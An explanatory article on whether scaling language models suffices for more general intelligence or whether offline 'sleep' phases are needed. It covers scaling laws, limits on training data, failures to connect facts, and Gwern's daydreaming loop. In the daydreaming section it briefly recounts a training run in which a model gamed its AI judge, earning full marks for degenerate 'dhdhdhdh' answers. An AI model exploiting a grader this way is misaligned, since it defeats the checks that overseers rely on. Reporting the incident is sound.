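# Whether scale alone is enough for more capable AI, or offline processing is also needed

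## What scale and offline processing mean

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Over the past decade, their developers have improved them largely by making them bigger. In this debate, scale means the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), the amount of training data, and the amount of computation, or compute, used in training. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general intelligence will come mainly from enlarging simple, general learning systems. Its supporters can point to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute.

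Other researchers think that a bigger model of the same kind would still need periods in which it takes in nothing new, much as animals' brains seem to use sleep to work over what they have recently learned. Offline processing is computation that a system carries out while it neither takes in new input nor answers a request, and that leaves a lasting change in its weights or stored memory. A sleep phase is a scheduled period of offline processing in an artificial system. How far current models lack offline processing depends on how developers train and run them.

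### How developers train and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers pass an enormous body of text through the network. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

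The score for this task is the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If *p* were 1/4 at every position, the loss would be log 4, or about 1.39. The perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, would be 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Pretraining loss is the loss on text outside the training set, measured before any later training.

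Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it by giving short codes to likely tokens. According to Pachocki, the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

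Post-training comes next, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding outcomes. In one version, people compare the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. In another, which developers use for mathematics and programming, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what models contain still comes from pretraining.

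Once developers release the model, its weights are normally frozen, so conversations don't change them. New information can still enter through the context window, the text that a model can attend to at one time. For example, a user can paste in a new contract and ask about one of its clauses, but the model loses access to the contract when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. The comparison fits a single release better than a product over its lifetime, because developers do fine-tune models later and connect them to databases of recent facts.

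Apart from the cost, the main obstacle to continually updating a model's weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network is trained on new material. The same weights serve many purposes, so an adjustment that reduces the error on new examples can increase it on old ones unless the training includes something to prevent this. *Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026) sorts the remedies into three families. Some methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, some reserve a frozen part of the network for each task, and others mix old examples, stored or regenerated, into the new training.

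### Offline processing and its forms

Mixing in old examples is already close to replay, the simplest form of offline processing, in which a learner revisits stored experience. *Phasor Agents* (2026) summarises a method published by Tadros and colleagues in 2022, which alternates ordinary training with offline periods. During these periods, the network reactivates earlier patterns without labels or new material. The method aims only to keep the network from forgetting what it has already learned.

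Consolidation moves recent, short-lived memory into a lasting form. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a model that stops whenever its context window is full. It goes over the accumulated text several times without new input, and each pass updates a fixed-size block of numbers called fast weights. The model then clears the window and continues. The fast weights remain after the text is cleared, but in training they are reset to zero for each new sequence. To make the memory more permanent, Behrouz and colleagues have the model transfer recent knowledge into newly added parameters.

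Recombination joins pieces of separate experiences into a combination that never occurred. Zahn and colleagues give the example of a dream in which a childhood kitchen opens onto a street from last week. Similarly, one of their two artificial systems puts stored scientific claims from different fields side by side and uses a language model to look for relations they share. Replay would instead present each claim again unchanged.

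Generated experience is training material that a system produces itself. The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. It became stronger than the leading chess program by playing against itself, without learning from human games. A language model can also write practice text and train on it, which Behrouz and colleagues call "dreaming".

Commercial products use the same word for a different operation, which changes only a text memory and leaves the model's weights as they are. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a "dreaming" feature for its Claude agents, programs that carry out long tasks and keep notes as they go. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and refines memory between them. According to the company's documentation, *Dreams*, a job reads the existing notes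 and up to 100 transcripts, then writes a new set of notes with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. This typically takes between minutes and a few hours. The old notes are kept, so a developer can compare the two sets and discard the new one. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) is a research version of the idea in which a model is trained to do the rewriting.

The definition of offline processing excludes longer reasoning while answering a request. Most leading models now write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they reply, which can use a lot of compute on a hard problem. But this reasoning happens during the request and doesn't change the model's weights, and if the same question comes up in a new session, the work starts again from nothing. Lee and colleagues' model does the extra computation in repeated passes before the question arrives, then answers in a single pass.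 "Sleep-time compute", which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, falls between these two approaches. A model works through a document in advance, guesses what users will ask, and saves the resulting notes. This counts as offline processing because the notes remain, even though the weights don't change.

A second confusion comes from the older term "offline reinforcement learning", which means learning from a fixed dataset. For example, a program might learn to run a heating plant from ten years of operators' logs, without controlling the plant during training. Here "offline" refers to the source of the data, not to rest or idle time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens sleep-time compute to offline reinforcement learning because an idle agent also improves by using data it has already collected. The comparison is only partly right, because the logs may be new to the heating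 program, whereas a sleep phase works on what the system has already encountered and may also generate new material.

Some cases are hard to classify. Reinforcement learning on checked problems largely meets the definition, since the model produces its own attempts, no user is waiting, and the weights change. Only the problems and the verdicts on its attempts come from outside, and Behrouz and colleagues allow "minimal" input during sleep. AlphaZero's entire training arguably meets the definition too. Developers therefore already do offline processing in this wide sense before release. Deployed models mostly lack a phase after release that processes experience from their own use and changes their weights.

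### Two readings of "scale alone"

Strictly, "scale alone" means using the same pretraining recipe with more parameters, text and compute, and adding nothing else. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, seems to have this sense in mind in a remark quoted by Transformer: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." No leading model of 2026 was made by scale alone in this sense, because all of them were also trained with reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger training runs. This shows that developers found other methods worth paying for, but not that scale alone would have failed.

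In the loose sense, scaling means applying more compute to any general method that improves with it. The idea comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods backed by massive computation usually beat attempts to build human insight into a machine. The essayist Gwern gives a sweeping version in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, describing intelligence as simply enough compute applied to a search over possible programs. Reinforcement learning and self-play count as scaling in this sense. A sleep phase would too, if it were general and more of it gave better results. Lee and colleagues do report that their model reasons better after a longer sleep.

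Whether scale alone is enough depends on which reading is meant. Someone who believes in sleep phases must reject the strict reading but can accept the loose one. On the loose reading, the dispute is about whether offline processing is a good use of compute and whether anything else could do the same job.

### What an offline phase is supposed to add

Advocates of offline processing claim two main benefits, one of which is that it resolves contradictions. Two stored claims contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. For example, someone may remember from the spring that the pharmacy shuts at six, and also remember buying aspirin there at seven last Thursday. The conflict may not matter for months, until they need the pharmacy one evening. Resolving it means noticing it, working out the explanation, and changing what is stored so that later plans are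 right. Anthropic's memory feature replaces a contradicted entry with the latest value, which is correct if the pharmacy's hours have changed but wrong if it stays open late only on Thursdays. A text memory at least has separate entries that can be compared side by side, which a network's weights do not.

The other benefit is that a system can produce situations it has never met by combining parts of those it has. A driver who has driven a small car in snow and a van on dry roads can picture a van sliding on an icy bend, and will brake earlier the first time it snows on a delivery day. Petrovici, Senn and Jordan argue that such "virtual experiences", in imagination and in dreams, may shape the brain's representations as much as actual sensory input does. Novelty alone is easy to produce, since random noise is also absent from experience. A language model with frozen weights can also describe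 the sliding van when asked. The stronger claim is that a system should produce such situations unprompted, pick out the informative ones and learn from them.

Both benefits are meant to serve more general intelligence, which here means success on unfamiliar tasks. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* distinguishes familiarity from difficulty. Solving a hard exam question that resembles thousands in the training data is weaker evidence of generality than solving an easy puzzle that resembles none of them. Gwern's definition instead concerns the process that produces the behaviour and does not mention unfamiliar tasks. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that he doubts humans are better at learning in general, and suggested that they may just be better at learning what matters in the human world. If so, "general" always means general over some range of tasks,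 and people who choose different ranges can disagree about how general the same model is.

It is also hard to establish that a task is unfamiliar. The site Transformer describes a system from a start-up, Unreasonable Labs, that was asked for a printed sheet that would be strong, flexible and light. The system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the proposal may be less inventive than it looks. When two Transformer journalists gave the problem to an ordinary language model, it proposed something similar.

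## The case that scale is enough

Supporters of scale usually begin with the history of AI research. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews seventy years of it and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the problem into a program, which helped at first, but a cruder method that could use far more computation later overtook it. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how strong players understand the game.

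Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who treats computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding human knowledge. But over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", far more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the rest. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. He is generalizing from past cases, and he does not single out language models as the system to scale up.

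Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes a more specific case, based on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but it was still trained only to predict the next word. It could nevertheless learn a task such as unscrambling anagrams from a few examples in the prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it. Gwern had suspected that the gains from size would be tailing off by 100 billion parameters, but they were not.

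Gwern defines the "strong" scaling hypothesis as the view that researchers need only find an architecture that can grow. Larger and larger networks will then develop more sophisticated behaviour, because this is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern attributes a "weak" version to DeepMind, whose researchers expected to reproduce a mammal's brain module by module, inventing each one and then enlarging it. Someone who thinks a sleep phase is one of the missing modules could accept the weak version and still expect to need enormous amounts of compute.

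The heads of the leading laboratories still defend similar views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, Amodei's basic model of scaling has not changed since 2017. He lists seven things that matter, including compute, the amount of data, its quality and distribution, and the length of training. This list is broader than scale in the strict sense because it includes the quality of data as well as the amount. Pachocki puts more weight on prediction itself and regards progress in training better compressors as the key to understanding where AI is heading.

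### Why predicting text could require understanding it

Gwern argues that getting better at predicting the next word amounts to becoming more intelligent. What people write depends on logic, physical causes and other people's motives, so a model that captures these things will predict the writing better. For example, when an invoice lists four prices and then a total, knowing what invoices look like is enough to predict that the total will be a number, but predicting the right number requires adding the prices.

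A network can memorise sums instead of learning to add, and early in training memorising is easier. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space needed for a general addition procedure. But the internet contains far more sums than that. With enough data, a network that has learned to add predicts better and needs less capacity than one that keeps memorising. A small network or dataset never forces the switch from memorising to adding, which is why Gwern calls neural networks "lazy".

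The essay tracks this learning in bits per character, a version of the loss that uses base-2 logarithms, so a choice between two equally likely options adds one bit. An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and learning how words are spelled reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and further reductions are tiny. Suppose a 70-character sentence describes Janelle and the ice cream she likes. A model that picks at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to its loss there, which is less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly changes the average loss.

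People who guess text letter by letter reach about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that the last gains in prediction require the deepest understanding, and that to match people, the models of 2020 would have had to gain most of what we call intelligence, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt or keeping track of who in a story is dead.

Gwern admits that this argument never felt convincing and compares it to a magic trick. A perfect predictor would have to understand its text, but a real network might need more text than exists to get there, or it might fill its capacity with more and more facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3, rather than the argument, changed Gwern's mind.

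### The scaling law, term by term

Gwern's confidence also rested on work by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who showed in 2020 that a model's loss falls along a smooth curve as size, data and compute grow. The best-known formula came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with

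L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. It is greater than zero because earlier text doesn't fully determine what follows. After "my sister's name is", even a perfect model has to divide its probability among many names.

The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited size, because a network with N parameters cannot match the ideal predictor even after perfect training. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of this penalty to interference between features, which occurs because a model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions. This interference is inversely proportional to the model's width.

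B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, since the network trains for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's size to a camera's aperture and its data to the exposure time, where increasing either one brings out finer detail.

The exponents α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink. If α were 1, doubling the model would halve the size penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues found an α of 0.34, so doubling the model removes only about a fifth of it. Their other constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

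To test the advice they drew from the formula, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the size penalty is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.083. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. The two penalties add up to 0.25, which is the part of the loss that scale can still reduce, and the predicted loss is 1.94.

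If a developer uses ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the run needs 100 times as much compute, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The size penalty falls to 0.038 and the data penalty to 0.086. The reducible part of the loss halves to 0.12, and the predicted loss falls to 1.81. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, falls from 6.9 to 6.1, and its floor is 5.4.

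These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. Their constants differed most in the floor and the data term. One of the original researchers confirmed that the main cause was how the fitting program added up the errors, which made it stop too early. The early stop also made the error margins too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β to two decimal places added a smaller error. The table applies both sets of constants to the same example.

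| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size penalty, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Reducible loss with ten times as much of each | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times as much of each | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Both versions of the formula predict about the same loss for Chinchilla, but they differ on how much further loss can fall. Their floors are 0.13 apart, which is about how much the hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss with the 2022 constants. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so the formula is much better at predicting the next model's loss than at showing how close that model is to the floor.

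Researchers also disagreed about how to divide a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and so made extra data look less useful. They also drew their conclusions from smaller models.

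Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, but scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. Since then, the usual rule of thumb has been 20 training tokens per parameter. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that published scaling laws disagree on the ratio, and that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each affect the answer. Developers also deliberately exceed 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

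### The rising cost of each gain

The same formula that makes scaling predictable also shows how much compute it requires. With the 2022 constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much compute, and halving it again takes about 10,000 times as much as at the start. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was among the earliest believers in scaling, now expects another hundredfold increase to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. He calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow.

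Defenders can reply that the compute in a scaling law is distinct from its price. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treats compute as an abstract amount of work, whose practical burden depends on how efficiently developers can do it. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that hardware delivers 1.4 times as much computation for the same price. A developer with a constant budget could then do the equivalent of 100 times as much computation after a little over three years. This is a good answer to the charge that scaling must soon become unaffordable, but a weaker defence of scale alone, because most of the gain in this calculation comes from people inventing better algorithms.

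Gwern instead replies that a small average improvement can matter a great deal. Most people handle nearly all everyday decisions equally well, but one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison. If the remaining prediction errors fall on the decisions that matter most, removing them may be worth the resources required. Whether they do cannot be determined from the loss figure.

### The supply of human text

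Compute can keep growing as long as someone pays for it, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training makes the best use of compute with about 21 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters, and about 216 trillion for a model with ten trillion. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error.

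A larger model cannot make up for the shortage of data. If Chinchilla had grown without limit while its training data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty would have vanished, but the data penalty of 0.163 would have kept the predicted loss from falling below 1.85. The model in the worked example, with only ten times the parameters and ten times the text, reaches 1.81.

Developers can train on the same text several times, but the formula predicts the results poorly. None of the training runs it is based on completed a full pass through its dataset. The formula also counts a page seen five times as five new pages, and it has no term for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on other text.

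More compute can make up for some of the missing text. In experiments with a fixed supply of text, researchers trained several models separately and combined their predictions. The best group scored 9 percent higher, on average over three standard tests, than the best single model trained in the ordinary way. Training a second model of the same size on the predictions of the first also reduced the loss. These results show that ordinary training doesn't extract everything from its data. However, the models had only a few hundred million parameters, and the gains could shrink at larger sizes. The other main response to the shortage is to train on text that models write themselves, which raises the question of whether a system can learn anything new from its own output.

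### Lower loss and new abilities

Even if a developer overcame the limits on money and text, larger models could still disappoint. An early essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepts that the loss will keep falling but denies that this leads to general intelligence. Its author expected people to make wonderful things with larger models, but did not expect the models to be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The author thought abstract reasoning would improve and still be weak compared with the models' other abilities.

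The difficulty is that a model can lower its average loss over all tokens in many ways. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* explains that models learn common patterns first and rarer ones later. The rare patterns include both steps in an unusual proof and the surnames of minor officials. Learning either lowers the loss, and a developer who sees only the average cannot tell which the model has learned. Gwern's claim about the last bits depends on there being enough rare patterns like the proof steps, and on the model learning them.

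The gains from better text prediction can be uneven. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and beat it in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it scored lower in formal logic (33 percent against 36) and college mathematics (32 percent against 37). Guessing would give 25 percent. Each subject has few questions, so the drops may be due to chance, but neither score is evidence that better prediction improved reasoning.

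Gwern acknowledged this gap in the argument. He projected that another thousandfold increase in compute after GPT-3 would reduce the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what new abilities that would bring, and added that nobody else seemed to know either.

Events since then have mostly favoured Gwern, since current models reason far better than the pessimistic essay predicted. But developers have also trained these models with reinforcement learning, so their reasoning doesn't show what a lower pretraining loss would have achieved alone. Even people who welcome the measure tend to want others alongside it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric.

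### Marcus's argument that pure scaling has failed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2025 that the industry had spent enormous sums betting that more data and compute would produce general intelligence, and that this approach had failed to do so. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he judged it an incremental advance that still invented facts and made basic reasoning errors. Marcus attributes these failures to neural networks generalising well to cases close to their training data and badly to cases far from it. Adding data increases the number of cases that are close, but some will always be too far away.

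Marcus also claimed some of the successes as evidence for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and an explicit model of the world. Several of the sharpest improvements came after developers let models run computer code, which follows explicit symbolic rules, so he did not count them as successes for scale.

Marcus is right that developers stopped relying on scale alone in the strict sense. A defender of the loose reading can agree without giving up their position, because reinforcement learning and tool use are also general methods that improve with compute. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes how the industry's target has moved from parameters to data, then to data quality and reinforcement learning. But if whatever works next also counts as scaling, no result could show that scaling had failed.

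Marcus's critics have a stronger answer to the idea that pretraining has stopped improving models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) bases the claim in its title on the same data. However, OpenAI measured that loss on its own codebase. Predicting such code well is a weak test of Marcus's main claim, which concerns problems unlike anything in the training data.

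## The case that an offline phase is missing

The argument for an offline phase is based on the worry that a language model could keep getting better at predicting text and still never draw many of the conclusions its knowledge supports.

1. A model with frozen weights cannot build on what it meets in use.
2. If two facts never appear together, the model doesn't draw the link between them unless something brings them together.
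3. Answering requests seldom brings them together.
4. Therefore the model needs a separate phase that does.

The claim about frozen weights is mostly true by definition. It becomes empirical only if "build on" also covers what a system can do with notes or a long context window. The claim that models leave separate facts unconnected is empirical, and several groups have tested it. The claim about requests is also empirical, but it rests mostly on arithmetic. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs. A request that gives the model ten facts covers 45 of them, and people tend to ask about the same things, so the two facts in most pairs never appear in the same request. Most pairs are also worthless, such as a pharmacy's opening hours and the boiling point of mercury, so this matters only if some of the pairs nobody asks about are valuable.

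Even if all three premises are true, they show only that something has to bring the facts together. A separate offline phase could do that, but better training might also make the links easier to draw, or the model might search its memory more widely while answering.

### Facts that models know but don't connect

Invented facts make a better test than facts about real people, because a model may have already read the answer to a question about real people. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked for the city where Russ's spouse was born. The training included the combined question for 450 such sets of facts, to teach the task, but only the separate facts for another 243. The models recalled those 243 sets of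 facts perfectly, but when they had to answer the combined question immediately, they named the right city no more often than chance.

The same models did well when they could write out the intermediate step. They also succeeded without writing it out if the two facts appeared in one training document or one prompt, or if they learned one of the facts in pretraining. For example, a model that has just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python can often say who created Kevin's favourite language. The failure is worst for pairs of newly learned facts, which are what a sleep phase would work on.

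Larger models have a milder form of the problem. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked three large open models questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. They used only questions for which the model knew every separate fact. The models always combined two facts when the prompt contained them, but did so only 37 to 64 percent of the time from memory. With four facts from memory, no model succeeded more than 12 percent of the time.

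More scale may narrow the gap, though slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could work out a person's birth year from that of someone else born in the same year. After a trillion tokens of training, Transformers (the standard design) with 8 billion parameters answered about 50 percent correctly, while most other models stayed close to random guessing. A supporter of scale can reasonably say that the ability has only begun to appear at that size. But Detkov and colleagues' three models are much larger, and even the best missed more than a third of the two-fact questions.

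Part of the failure comes from the way fine-tuning stores a fact. Suppose it teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. To name her country's head of state, the model first has to identify her country in its middle layers. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's answer near the output and leaves the old country in the middle layers. Shi added a term to the training loss that pulls the model's internal state for "Lena Hart's country" towards its state for the word "Japan". Accuracy on such questions rose from 30 percent to between 62 and 71 percent in three models, compared with only 51 to 54 percent on facts the models had already learned.

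Shi's result weakens the case for a separate phase, since a better training method removes much of the failure. However, the model still makes the link only when asked.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) starts from a puzzle posed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously, and the models had enormous knowledge, but none seemed to have produced a major breakthrough or an unexpected insight. AI systems have since made major discoveries, so the puzzle no longer holds in that form. However, solving a famous open problem answers a question people had already asked, and Gwern is more interested in connections that nobody would think to ask about.

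Gwern's essay suggests that models lack both the ability to learn from experience and the habit of thinking when idle. People suddenly think of things that were far from their minds, such as a pun, a clever retort hours too late, or whether the stove is off. Gwern guesses that the brain constantly tests unrelated pairs of memories in the background and makes us aware only of the interesting results. Gwern acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is right, and offers a four-step "day-dreaming loop" for language models to illustrate what an answer might look like.

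1. **Sample.** The system picks two stored concepts at random.
2. **Generate.** A model looks for connections between them that aren't obvious, such as an analogy, a shared problem or a contradiction.
3. **Filter.** A second model, the critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. **Store.** Ideas that survive go back into memory, where later rounds can combine them with others.

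Suppose one note explains why supermarkets put milk at the back of the shop, and another records that hospital staff often walk past the hand-gel dispensers. The generator might propose putting the gel beside something staff already have to fetch. If the critic approves, the system stores the idea and may later pair it with a note about fire extinguishers. Gwern thinks pairs are enough because combinations of three or more can build up from pairs the system has already stored.

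The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to create. But a critic that is a language model can be fooled. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 about a training run in which a model appeared to have become perfect at mathematics because the model judging it gave full marks to answers that had turned into "dhdhdhdh". Gwern recognises this danger and suggests that ideas may need outside review before the system saves them.

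### What the daydreaming tax would come to

Almost all pairs of ideas yield no useful connection, and Gwern calls the cost of searching through them a "daydreaming tax". Nobody knows the hit rate. In an early attempt, Boris Smus wrote a script that asked GPT-3 to connect two random notes from his collection. He found the results "often nonsensical and surreal". Current models would do better, but it is unclear by how much.

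Suppose that one pair in 10,000 yields a useful idea, and that the generator and critic together read 2,500 tokens and write 1,200 per pair, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Each pair then costs 0.85 cents, and each useful idea costs $85. A collection of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs, so going through all of them would cost about $4,200 and produce about 50 useful ideas.

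Checking the ideas could easily cost more than generating them, so the quality of the critic matters more than the price of tokens. If the critic wrongly passes one bad idea in a hundred, about 100 bad ideas come through with every good one. An expert who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each would add about $1,000 to the price of a useful idea. Without the expert, the bad ideas go into memory and become material for later rounds.

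New ideas could also lead to more ideas, because each one added to the store forms a pair with every note already there. In a collection of 1,000 notes, one new idea creates about 1,000 pairs, which at the assumed rate yield an average of 0.1 further ideas. Above 10,000 notes, each idea leads on average to more than one other, and the ideas multiply. This assumes that the hit rate stays the same, but the best combinations may well be found first. Gwern cites a simple economic model by Charles Jones in which innovation continues at a steady rate, or even explodes, although the easy discoveries come first. It is unclear whether stored notes would behave like Jones's model.

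Gwern estimates from the human example that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as the work users ask for, but doesn't estimate the cost of each pair. Running it where electricity is cheapest would save only a little. Restricting the search to topics the user cares about might exclude the most valuable links, which could be between the most distant ideas. Since few customers would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight, Gwern expects the laboratories to run daydreaming systems themselves and train small, cheap models on the results. Rivals could not easily copy those results by questioning the models, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

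Gwern wrote all this while still defending scale. *LLM Daydreaming* describes the loop as a possible way to scale reinforcement learning, with billions of dollars of compute behind it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, last revised a few weeks or months earlier, in May 2025, calls the scaling view broadly correct. It adds that current deep learning has no known equivalent of sleep, "nor any apparent need for it", since ordinary training can already replay old data. It argues that dreams are probably an extra that gets more out of each experience. The essay suggests that long inactive periods would help the more brain-like networks it proposes, but Gwern rates that whole proposal "unlikely".

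### The argument from amnesia

Gwern, like Behrouz and colleagues, draws a comparison with anterograde amnesia, and points out that no one with the condition is known to have produced a major novelty. This is weak evidence, because the condition is rare and often follows serious brain damage, and hardly anyone without it produces a major novelty either.

Behrouz and colleagues use the comparison to point out that models lack a step that moves material from the context window into the weights. Full retraining costs too much to do often, and repeated fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting. Developers could instead let parts of the network update while it is in use, as the group did in an earlier design.

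Behrouz and colleagues now consider updating during use insufficient, for three reasons. It mainly strengthens what the model retrieves often. Each update depends only on the current context, so it doesn't connect new material to the rest of the model's knowledge. And because the updates don't compress what they store, they gradually use up the network's capacity. If a landlord discusses rent with a model every week and mentions a boiler recall once, updates during use would reinforce the information about rent and barely register the recall. A separate phase could go back to the recall and check it against the model's knowledge of each flat.

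These are good reasons to give a model time for work that no request calls for, but they don't show that it has to stop answering requests in the meantime. Since software, unlike a brain, can be copied, one copy of a model could consolidate the day's material while another kept serving users. Gwern's loop also runs in the background. The amnesia argument supports a separate process, which may or may not be a sleep phase.

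### Contradictions and situations never met

Supporters of an offline phase say it would resolve contradictions and produce situations the system has never encountered. No prominent author seems to call for both benefits. The case for both combines several people's proposals.

Karpathy comes closest to making this case. In his interview with Patel, he said that models lack a phase in which they think obsessively about what has happened, write practice material about it and distil the result into their weights, perhaps as a small add-on for each user. He would also like a stage of pretraining in which a model considers new material and "tries to reconcile it with what it already knows". He thinks a book prompts a human reader to think, whereas a model only predicts its words. But when Patel mentioned a theory that dreams prevent overfitting by putting people in weird situations, Karpathy called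 it interesting and didn't say that machines need something similar. He was also cautious about his own suggestion, because a model's reflections on a book are too similar, and training on them for too long makes the model worse.

Gwern's generator looks for contradictions to find new ideas, but nothing in the loop removes a wrong entry. Behrouz and colleagues use "dreaming" mainly to have the model practise recently acquired knowledge.

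One proposal on an online forum aims its nightly search at unresolved material. During the day, the model would mark concepts it predicts badly. At night, it would look for concepts in any subject that have the same structure and merge them into a general rule. For example, it might match back-pressure in a car exhaust with inflation in an economy, since in both something flows against a limited capacity. The system would reject any match it couldn't explain in plain English. The proposal reports no experiment, and bad prediction is an unreliable sign of contradiction because a model can be confident of two claims that cannot both be true.

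### Whether long context or stored notes would do the same

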